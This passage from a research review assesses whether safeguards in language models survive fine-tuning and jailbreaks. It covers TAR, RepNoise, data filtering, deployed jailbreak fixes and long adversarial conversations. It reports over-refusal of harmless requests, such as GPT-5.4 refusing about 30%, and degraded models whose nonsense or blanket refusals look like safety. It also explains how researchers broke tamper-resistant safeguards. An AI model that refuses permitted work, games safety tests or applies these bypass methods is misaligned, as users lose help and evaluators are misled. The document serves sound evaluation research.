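|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.7% | 35.8% | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.4% | 76.8% | 6.8% | 7.0% |

By this measure, mathematics training did little damage to three of the models and made the fourth much safer.

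Accuracy is equally useful for judging methods that try to protect refusals. SafeLoRA adjusts the fine-tuned weights to keep them closer to the direction of the model's original safety training. On Llama-3.1-8B, its safest checkpoint had a harmfulness rate of 2.5% but an accuracy of only 49.7%, having lost most of what the model gained from the mathematics training. Its most accurate checkpoint reached 67.8% accuracy with a harmfulness rate of 3.2%. A paper that reported only the lowest harmfulness rate would present a checkpoint that few users would want.

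### How lost ability can look like safety

As with gradient ascent, a collapsed model can score well on refusal tests. In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse the harmless requests instead of answering them. Its attack success rate fell to 0%, but it gave the same one-sentence refusal to all 520 harmful test requests and all 200 harmless ones. A second version, trained on more varied refusals, also scored 0% but refused 66.5% of the harmless requests, compared with 3.0% for the original model. Wang and colleagues had expected the experiment to support their explanation of fine-tuning reversal, but they report it as unresolved because neither model refused selectively.

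In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the researchers started with two models that rarely refused: Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the refusals. They trained both models to avoid internal activity that a detector associated with harmful text, and updated the detector as the models changed. They trained for up to 50 steps and chose the checkpoint with the least harmful answers among those that kept at least 95% of the model's general ability.

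At these checkpoints, at most 1% of responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Some responses answered a harmless reading of the request, such as by giving a recipe in reply to a question about bombs. Others appeared to comply but contained no usable instructions. A large share, especially from Mistral, was broken text such as endless numbering.

The 95% rule measures ability with exam questions, mathematics and ordinary instructions, so it didn't exclude these checkpoints. A model can pass all of those tests and still produce nonsense when someone asks about a dangerous subject. Nonsense doesn't help an attacker, so the lower harm score isn't false, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to refuse or would sensibly answer a legitimate question on a sensitive subject. The paper's tests of whether the effect lasts involve deliberate tampering, so they don't show how well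 it would last when a user fine-tunes the model on ordinary data.

Safety evaluations can also count a loss of ability as harmfulness. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers, and some then answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. For Qwen3-4B, this training raised the harmfulness rate from 27.0% to 48.7%, while mathematics training lowered it to 8.5%. A check for refusal phrases would also misclassify these replies as harmful, because a single letter contains no refusal.

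They recommend measuring perplexity on the answers to the safety questions themselves, which should reveal most broken text. Perplexity would not reveal a model that gives the same fluent refusal to every request, so evaluators also need to test harmless requests, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Safety measures added during pretraining

Some researchers add safety measures during pretraining because later refusal training often affects only the first few words of a response. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote harmful web text to explain its dangers and added examples of refusals and moral lessons. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without these changes, gave them all similar refusal training, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K. The table gives the attack success rate at each stage.

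| Stage tested | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44% | 11% |
| After instruction tuning, with refusal training | near zero | near zero |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 38.8% | 20.0% |

Testing only after instruction tuning would have shown almost no benefit from safety pretraining, making the intervention look worse than it is. The size of the later increase is less certain, because the paper also says that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled during mathematics fine-tuning. That would put the earlier rate at almost 10%, not near zero. The first row also comes from a different test, in which the models complete harmful text, so the 44% and 38.8% are not directly comparable.

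Another version marked harmful passages with a warning tag during pretraining, then used the tag to steer the model away from such text when it wrote answers. Its attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning was about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the tag only during instruction tuning. Pretraining only on the safest data led to a higher attack success rate (43.8%) than making no change (38.8%).

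In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%, and trained a fourth model only on text already classed as safe. They tested the models at the same three stages, the last one after one epoch of fine-tuning on GSM8K.

With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models after pretraining and after instruction tuning. After mathematics fine-tuning, the preferred start is 0% or 20% in the results caption and about 20% in the main text. A team that tested only the first two stages might therefore have chosen 60%, and the abstract still recommends starting between 20% and 60%. When Sam and colleagues used the warning tag to steer the answers, starting at 0% was best at every stage. They averaged the ordinary-generation results over five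 rounds of sampled answers, which doesn't capture how much the results would change if they repeated the pretraining.

These experiments support the claim that safety pretraining roughly halved the attack success rate after this particular fine-tuning, but they don't justify calling the protection durable. Maini and colleagues describe their models as "highly robust" to harmless fine-tuning, yet the version without tags still fulfilled one in five harmful requests after one short round on GSM8K. That dataset has about 7,500 training problems, so one epoch in batches of 16 takes about 470 steps.

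Longer fine-tuning could make the result look better or worse. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell, so a test after one epoch may measure a model when it is near its most harmful. Fraser and colleagues found no such recovery in compliance. To call the protection durable, researchers would need to test the models over several epochs and on several kinds of data, and report the results at each point.

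### What remains unknown about frontier models

The models with downloadable weights in the refusal experiments had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Many people who adapt a model themselves use one of this size, so the results are directly relevant to them. The results are much weaker evidence about the most capable models.

Some effects may be specific to small models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness and compliance agreed more closely in larger models, and that their two 8B models ended training about as safe as they began. But 8 billion parameters is small, and four models are too few to establish a trend. GPT-4o-mini is the only commercial model Fraser and colleagues tested, and OpenAI's extra safeguards make it impossible to tell what fine-tuning did to the model itself. Users who fine-tune a frontier model usually do so through an interface like OpenAI's, so the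 safety of the result depends on the provider's safeguards as well as on the refusal training.

The datasets are also narrow, consisting mostly of general instructions, school mathematics and science or reading questions, and the tests are mainly single requests in English. A hospital or a computer-security company might have data full of legitimate requests that a cautious model tends to refuse. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such data could weaken refusals more than school mathematics does, but the researchers created their examples to have this effect, so these experiments don't measure the risk from real professional data.

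## Repeat evaluations of safeguards claimed to be durable

Ordinary refusal training is not designed to withstand deliberate tampering. For models whose weights anyone can download, some research teams have built safeguards that are, and have reported that these survive thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other teams retested them, several failed well within the claimed number of steps. In two cases, repeating the original attack with the training examples in a different order was enough to break the safeguard.

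### Same attack, different order of examples

To build TAR, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first scrambled the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on texts about hazardous topics. They then trained the model against many simulated fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps, adjusting its weights so that its predictions on such texts would stay close to random after an attack.

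The TAR paper tested its safeguards against 28 attacks, most of which ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. Before the attacks, TAR had cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 70.5% to 24.0%, about the level of guessing. After them, accuracy averaged 31.3%, compared with 57% to 60% for four other methods. The abstract claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning".

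Qi and colleagues tested this claim in a 2025 ICLR paper on durable safeguards. They reran three of the 1,000-step attacks with the original code, five times each, changing only the random seed. In the original tests, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had restored accuracy to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for each attack, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning.

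The originally reported figures all fell within the range of the reruns, so nothing suggests that Tamirisa and colleagues misreported them. They drew their conclusion from too few runs of an attack whose results varied widely. If an attack succeeds in one run out of three, a single run has a two-in-three chance of failing, while the chance that five runs all fail is about 13%.

Picking the best of five runs inflates a score, but by far too little to explain an increase of about 35 percentage points. With 1,273 biology questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 25% is about 1.2 points. An attacker can also keep the best run and discard the others. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025) likewise found that the same attack on TAR could succeed from some starting conditions and fail from others.

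RepNoise, another method from 2024, had the same weakness. It trains a model to turn its internal activity on harmful questions into random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order and always chose the model's most likely next word, so repeating the test would have given the same result.

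Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three step sizes, the worst run made the model almost as harmful as one without RepNoise. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples also largely restored the model's harmful answers, even though the model had appeared to resist fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful ones.

The RepNoise developers had already warned that larger step sizes could break the defence. Qi and colleagues checked their implementations with both original teams. Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, later led the 2026 paper on why removing information does not guarantee slow recovery. That paper cites the repeat tests as evidence that existing safeguards have limited robustness. Its argument also undermines the original explanation for RepNoise, which was that removing harmful information made the behaviour difficult to restore.

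### Why thousands of steps can be a weak test

TAR failed after 1,000 steps, a fifth as many as in the longest attack it had supposedly withstood. A longer attack is a stronger test only if the extra steps bring the attacker closer to success. In one of the original tests, the loss stayed high for all 1,000 steps and stopped falling after step 200. The last 800 steps therefore did not make that test much harder to pass.

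Qi and colleagues found that in failed attacks, the first few steps changed the weights by extremely large amounts, which probably damaged the model so badly that it could not relearn the material. When they adjusted the attack to keep early training stable, using the same total number of steps, the loss fell smoothly and accuracy recovered consistently. Much of TAR's apparent strength seems to have come from this early instability, which an attacker can avoid.

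They also recovered much of the accuracy by fine-tuning on the retain set, which should not have contained the knowledge TAR was meant to remove. This suggests that TAR had only suppressed that knowledge. A control model that had never learned the material would make the evidence stronger, because training on related biology might help any model answer these questions.

### How the average hid two successful attacks

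Two of the original 28 attacks used LoRA, which needs less compute than full fine-tuning, and both largely broke TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues reported this in their paper and expected that future work could easily fix the problem. The paper also charts each attack's biology result separately, but its main table gives only the average over all 28 attacks, which the two successful attacks barely change.

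If the two LoRA attacks each restored accuracy to 65%, the other 26 must have averaged 28.7% for the overall average to be 31.3%. The two successes therefore raised the average by only 2.6 points. Adding more failed attacks would lower the average without making the safeguard any harder to break. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the highest accuracy after any attack is the more useful figure.

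The 28 attacks were also less varied than their number suggests. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of them applied the same kind of fine-tuning to the same biology dataset with different settings. If many of those settings make training unstable, a single weakness in the attacks can look like many successes for the defence.

Some of the tests had also influenced TAR's design. After one type of attack broke an earlier version, Tamirisa and colleagues added it to the attacks used in TAR's training. In the revised paper, this reduced average accuracy after two attacks of that type from 58.7% to 29.7%. TAR therefore improved against a known attack, but this is little evidence of how it would perform against one its developers had not considered.

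### The corrected version and its side effects

The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on the WMDP biology questions in the standard test format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the answers from its full replies, accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced this weakness to their retain set, the training data meant to preserve the knowledge the model should keep. It contained a significant amount of material that the model was supposed to forget. After they cleaned the data and trained a second version with the same method, accuracy no longer rose in the chat format. The reruns in which accuracy exceeded 60% used this second version, at the developers' request, so cleaning the data did not fix the weakness to fine-tuning.

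The second version also garbled its answers to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" Qi and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is how poorly another language model, GPT-2, predicted the answers to 100 such questions. The table lists the perplexity with some of their other results.

| Measure | Original model | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
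| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Perplexity of answers on harmless biology | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

Tamirisa and colleagues had measured the loss of ability with MMLU, which fell by about ten points, and called it a modest trade-off. You can't tell from that score that the model can barely do school mathematics any more. Both versions also complied with general harmful requests more often than the original model, probably because the training had damaged the original model's refusals. The second version did better than the first on most of these measures, but its answers to harmless biology questions were much worse.

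The developers also investigated why changing the order of the examples mattered so much, and found that their software had replaced the random seeds they had set with a default one. The test attacks had therefore presented examples in orders that TAR had already encountered during training. After fixing this, they repeated one 1,000-step attack five times. The loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in every run, then varied between runs.

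They then revised the paper to report 26 attacks with three seeds each, and the average accuracy after an attack rose to 35.2%. The abstract now claims resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. The correction was candid and useful, but they chose 500 steps after seeing where the curves began to diverge, which is post-hoc window selection. The claim would be more convincing if TAR also held for 500 steps against attacks that weren't used to choose that limit.

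Averaging over three seeds can also hide a successful attack. If two runs end at 27% and one at 60%, the average is 38%, which looks like partial protection even though one of the three attacks succeeded.

### Searching for the worst case

Evaluators can depend less on any one attack by searching for the settings that do the most damage. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) did this for 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. It used nine kinds of tampering attack and ran 40 search trials for each combination of model and attack, or 7,560 in all.

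They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that were compliant, specific and convincing. They accepted only trials in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro fell by no more than a tenth of its starting value. Without such a limit, the search can select models that have lost much of their general capability. When they maximised the harmfulness score alone, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%.

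With the limit in place, the worst-case harm score exceeded 0.74 for every model. Each worst-case score is the highest of up to 360 noisy scores, so it is biased against the defences, and small differences between models mean little. But the high scores did not depend on one lucky trial. For the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average across the malicious attacks was 0.85, almost as high as the worst case of 0.88.

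The scores reflect both the loss of safeguards and how weak those safeguards were before tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct started at 0.64, so much of its final score of 0.90 reflects weak refusals in the released model.

TAR lowered the worst case from 0.88 to about 0.76, the clearest benefit among the five published defences, but it also lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro from about 45% to 18% before any attack. The search limits how much ability an attack may remove, measured from this lower starting point. The TAR model would get only about 100 of the 560 questions right, so an attack could remove no more than about ten correct answers. Some of TAR's advantage may therefore come from the model having less ability left to misuse.

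Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, using the settings from the original papers, and none withstood the full set of attacks. To see whether better settings would help, they tuned two of the defences against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps on almost entirely harmless data. On Qwen3-8B, tuning one of them, Booster, reduced the harm score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every tuned defence still had a harm score of at least 0.82. A paper that reported only the weakened attack could present tuned Booster as a near-complete success.

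Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller test of 30 trials per attack, in which Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review in which developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while other teams' tests suggest that the best safeguards withstand only several hundred.

### Does filtering the training data slow an attacker?

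TamperBench tested only whether models refuse harmful requests. Another approach is to stop a model from learning dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A filtered model is close to the ideal reference for unlearning, which is a model that never saw the forget set.

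They then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. This suggests that filtering had kept the knowledge out, because harmless text should not restore something the model never learned.

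The attack was long but covered few settings. The published curves average four runs, two of full fine-tuning and two with LoRA, all at one step size. They show the spread between runs, so a successful run is easier to notice than in TAR's average. A different step size or training method might still have worked much faster.

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the result by rescaling some of the weights in two of these models. Rescaling requires no extra training or data, and it changes how fast a model relearns without changing its outputs. They then trained the filtered and unfiltered models on 1,172 WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, with three seeds, and kept another 100 questions for testing.

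| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, original | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The advantage of filtering disappeared on the training questions, where the rescaled filtered model caught up with the original unfiltered one. On the held-out questions, the rescaled model remained 6 points behind. When the unfiltered model was slowed, it learned more slowly than the original filtered model and scored slightly lower on the held-out questions, but its final accuracy on the training questions was still higher.

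These results show that the recovery speed of two models under one attack does not reliably indicate how much knowledge the filtering removed. A developer could make an unfiltered model look more durable simply by rescaling it, and an attacker could undo the rescaling just as easily. O'Brien and colleagues did not test rescaled versions, so this problem could have affected their comparison.

A successful attack of 293 steps would refute a claim of resistance to 10,000 steps, because an attacker can stop there. But it is not clear that this attack restored biological knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology test, so they removed questions whose answers models could guess without reading the question. Rosati and colleagues used the full test and trained the models on its questions, so the models could have learned the same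 shortcut. The rescaled filtered model scored only 8 points more than this shortcut would, on a held-out set of 100 questions, where an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. Repeating the attack with three seeds doesn't reduce that error, because all three runs used the same questions.

The short run also can't show what would happen over 10,000 steps of training on scientific text. Even before rescaling, the filtered model reached 60% accuracy on the training questions only 25 steps after the unfiltered one, a gap of one measurement interval. The advantage reported in *Deep Ignorance* lasted for thousands of steps. The short run may measure how quickly a model adapts to a multiple-choice test, while *Deep Ignorance* may measure how quickly it learns biology.

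The comparison also lacks an unfiltered model rescaled to learn faster. Rosati and colleagues judge a guarantee by the version that relearns fastest, so the comparison should be between the fastest filtered model and the fastest unfiltered one. Filtering might still provide an advantage there. Rosati and colleagues used only one step size and a simple form of training, and they note that the effect of rescaling needs separate analysis for other training methods.

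Their conclusion is stronger in the introduction, where they describe the earlier tamper resistance as "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". Parameterization here means the particular set of weights used, out of those that would produce the same outputs. Later they limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget, which fits the evidence, and say that filtering may still be useful. To settle the dispute, researchers could rescale both models for speed, try several step sizes, continue for thousands of steps and test on the questions that are harder to guess.

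### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

Some attacks change a model's instructions or internal activity without further training, so a safeguard that withstands many fine-tuning steps can still fail at step zero. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports large increases in harmful answers from three models under such attacks, including one made with safety pretraining and another with a safeguard against harmful fine-tuning.

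Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and a second safeguard, SEAM, which is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. They report that attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and benchmark. On one set of requests, the rate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 5% to 26% with TAR and from 2% to 73% with SEAM. On another benchmark, the TAR model already fulfilled 29% of requests before the attack, so the starting rate was not always below 10%.

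The attack budget still matters in these tests, but it is measured in attempts. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as fulfilled if any of 96 variants of the attack worked. For the SEAM model with the 73% rate, a variant chosen at random succeeded only 4% of the time, while one chosen for its performance on separate requests succeeded 58% of the time. An attacker who prepares in advance may therefore need only a single attempt.

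They also trained their own version of TAR, using simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of the original 64, so their results may understate what the original training achieves. Attacks without fine-tuning also vary in strength, and the one that Hossain and colleagues included in TamperBench increased harm comparatively little in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Filtering the training data has a different weakness, because a model can still use information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, while models that also had circuit breaking largely did not. When the researchers combined fine-tuning with the supplied abstracts, none of the safeguards held.

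## Observations of jailbreak fixes in deployed systems

Nobody can repair a safeguard in model weights that other people have already downloaded, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it at any time and may fix a jailbreak within weeks of hearing about it. The company usually reports how well the fix works at launch, when fixes appear most effective.

### Why a fix looks best on the day it ships

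Developers build a fix around the prompts that exposed the weakness, and those are the obvious prompts to test it on. Nobody outside the company has seen the fix at that point, so nobody has tried to get around it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a fix for a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a model released on 9 June 2026. Within days of the release, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. On 30 June, Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, so it isn't an estimate of how often jailbreaks fail in general.

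Anthropic also wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But the public had access to the model for only about three days before Anthropic suspended it on 12 June after a government order. Experts were still testing the model, but a few months of public use without one being found would have made the claim much stronger.

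OpenAI published jailbreak results for GPT-5.6 from before and after a fix. It used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks before OpenAI added protections and on none afterward.

In the same document, OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, and UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones. The two results are compatible because the automated attack stayed the same after the fix, while the human testers could change their approach. The testers also had help that real attackers lack, including the exact policy wording and the safety monitor's reasoning,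 so real attackers would probably have needed longer.

A later test can give a worse result because new jailbreaks are in circulation, because the testers worked harder, or because they held longer conversations with the model. These causes are easy to confuse, since the longer a system has been public, the more people have tried to break it.

### Old prompts on new versions

The simplest way to study the effect of calendar time is to run the same prompts on successive versions of a model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* with 100 questions that a chatbot is not supposed to answer directly. They asked each question on its own and then with a well-known jailbreak prompt, and labelled every answer by hand.

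| Model version | Plain question answered | Answered with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 21% | 78% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 5% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 8% | 96% |

GPT-4's 47-point drop with the jailbreak is far too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. But the prompt had more votes than any other in a large public collection, so OpenAI had ample opportunity to prepare for it. The drop therefore doesn't show how the June version would have handled a jailbreak written in July.

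*JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models. Part of that drop may be real progress against jailbreaks of all kinds, and part may only reflect that developers had time to study the older methods. Some smaller models also resisted the more complicated jailbreaks because they couldn't follow the instructions.

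*Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's routine regression tests, which confirm that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods still fail on its new model, GPT-6 Astra. This is sensible engineering, but an outsider who reruns the same prompts will almost inevitably find an improvement. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 refused 59%. How much of that gain carries over to new attacks depends on how different they are from the ones OpenAI prepared for. OpenAI also ran a new round of attacks, which is a better test than rerunning old ones.

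A new version can also seem safer because it refuses more requests of all kinds. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 include three earlier models tested on biology prompts. The table shows how often each model avoided giving an unsafe answer and how often it avoided refusing a harmless request. These figures are for the models without the filters around them.

| Model | Severe requests: no unsafe answer | Dual-use requests: no unsafe answer | Harmless requests: no needless refusal |
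|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 has the best safety figures, but it refused about 30% of harmless requests. Comparing only GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 would show safety rising, while starting from GPT-5.4 would show a slow decline. The last column weakens both conclusions, because much of the change could come from OpenAI adjusting how cautious the models are.

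Harmful behaviour also does not fall steadily from version to version. *DelusionEval* (2026) measures how often chatbots that have not been jailbroken behave in ways linked to users' delusions. The rate for one category of these behaviours rose from 32.3% in GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% in GPT-5.4.

### Why the cause of a change is hard to identify

Companies can change a system without changing its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested two ChatGPT models through OpenAI's API. Another AI played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas for 20 turns. The study compared its results from October 2025 with those of an earlier benchmark from August, which used the same 14 opening prompts.

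In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, as positive behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting help. In October, the model under the same API name showed roughly the reverse ratio. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a change in the test probably doesn't explain the shift. OpenAI probably updated ChatGPT-5, but an outsider can't tell whether it changed the weights, the standing instructions or something else, and so can't attribute the improvement to a particular safety intervention.

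Results also depend on how testers access the model. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much negative behaviour from ChatGPT-4o through the API as in the chat window, although OpenAI describes the API version as matching the chat version. A team that tested through the API before a fix and in the chat window after it could report a large improvement even if the fix did nothing.

Sometimes the same name refers to two models on the same day. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August 2026, while OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, kept the July version. OpenAI disclosed this and labels the versions by month, so researchers can say which one they tested. With Fable 5, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. An evaluator who saves only the text of the answer may therefore score Opus 4.8's answer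 as Fable 5's.

Before attributing a change to an update, researchers also need to know how much the results vary without one. Chen and colleagues measured this with a survey of opinion questions. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed, but running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews this and several later retests of deployed models, and notes that none of them reports the smallest change it could have detected.

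### Expert hours to a jailbreak

If every system can eventually be jailbroken, the useful measurement is how much work it takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one system, but needed more than 7 hours and a new universal jailbreak to break the other. Both attacks worked about equally well.

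The result depends on how long testing lasts. A one-hour test would have broken one system and made the other look secure, while an eight-hour test would have broken both. The number of expert hours needed to find a jailbreak is a form of hitting time, and it is more informative than the verdict from either test. If the testers stop without finding a jailbreak, their hours are censored and give only a lower limit on the time needed.

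The fortyfold difference isn't evidence that a particular fix worked, because it comes from one timing on each of two unnamed systems, and other experts might have been faster or slower. Biological misuse is also among the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that in UK AISI's testing, a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer who quoted only the biology figure would make the system sound about thirty times harder to jailbreak than it was for other harmful content.

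The time testers take to find a jailbreak is hard to compare across launches. UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal cybersecurity jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and found several for GPT-5.6 within hours. The safeguards could have improved without lengthening that time, because a team gets better with practice. OpenAI says the private companies that test its models carry techniques over from one launch to the next. A fair comparison would need testers with similar experience and the same access each time.

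OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour jailbreak, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final setup because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that this setup blocked every serious jailbreak verified in its other outside testing campaigns. Those attacks were already known, so the result doesn't show how long a new one would have taken.

A bug bounty, which invites outsiders to report weaknesses, can bring in many more testers. Anthropic opened one for Fable 5. To measure effort from the results, Anthropic would have to record the hours all testers spent, including testers who found nothing. The number of successful reports could fall because the safeguards improved or because people lost interest.

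### Success by number of attempts

Attackers can use software to repeat an attack many times, so effort can also be measured in attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63%. A fix that halves the chance per attempt to 0.5% lowers that figure to 39%, but 200 attempts bring it back to 63%. Doubling the number of attempts needed is useful if each one takes much time or money, but it is nearly worthless when attackers can repeat the attack with almost no time or money.

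Independence is a strong assumption. The table shows three hypothetical systems that each fulfil 1% of harmful requests when the evaluator tries each request once.

| Where the 1% comes from | Fulfilled after 1 attempt | Fulfilled within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance per attempt | 1% | 63% |
| One request in ten has a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | 10% |
| One request in a hundred always works, the rest never | 1% | 1% |

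Evaluators can't tell these systems apart by trying each prompt once, so they have to repeat the same prompts. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) includes such a test, in which a judge scored ten answers per prompt for harm. Most prompts got similar scores every time, but for nearly one in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. In real systems, then, some requests seem to behave like the first row of the table and others like the last.

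Compounding probabilities can also help the defender. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. If an attacker needs 50 exchanges and the safeguards independently let each one through 90% of the time, the whole sequence gets through only about 0.5% of the time. But this protection depends on the outcomes being independent. A universal jailbreak that works once will probably keep working, so OpenAI prioritises universal jailbreaks over ones that work for a single task.

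Repeated attempts are also riskier for an attacker in a deployed system than in a benchmark, because OpenAI can restrict or ban an account that keeps triggering its monitors. An attack that needs 100 tries may therefore be impractical even though it scores 63% in a laboratory. To count this as a benefit of a safeguard, a developer would need to report how many attempts accounts typically make before the safeguard stops them.

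### Long conversations

A safeguard can also weaken within a single conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts, but eventually give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

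Controlled tests have since found the same pattern with hostile users. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a user kept pursuing a harmful aim after the model refused. The researchers followed samples of 50 conversations to a depth of 101 and repeated this with 50 random seeds for each model-prompt pair. Every model that refused at first became substantially more likely to comply. For Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the share of safe responses fell to 15%, the lowest in the study.

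In these conversations, length and pressure increase together, because every new message is another jailbreak attempt. A cleaner experiment keeps the attack the same and changes only what came before it. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) does this and concludes that a single attack success rate, measured without earlier context, can be an incomplete measure of robustness. Comparing a harmful request at the start of a conversation with the same request after a long harmless chat would show the effect of length alone.

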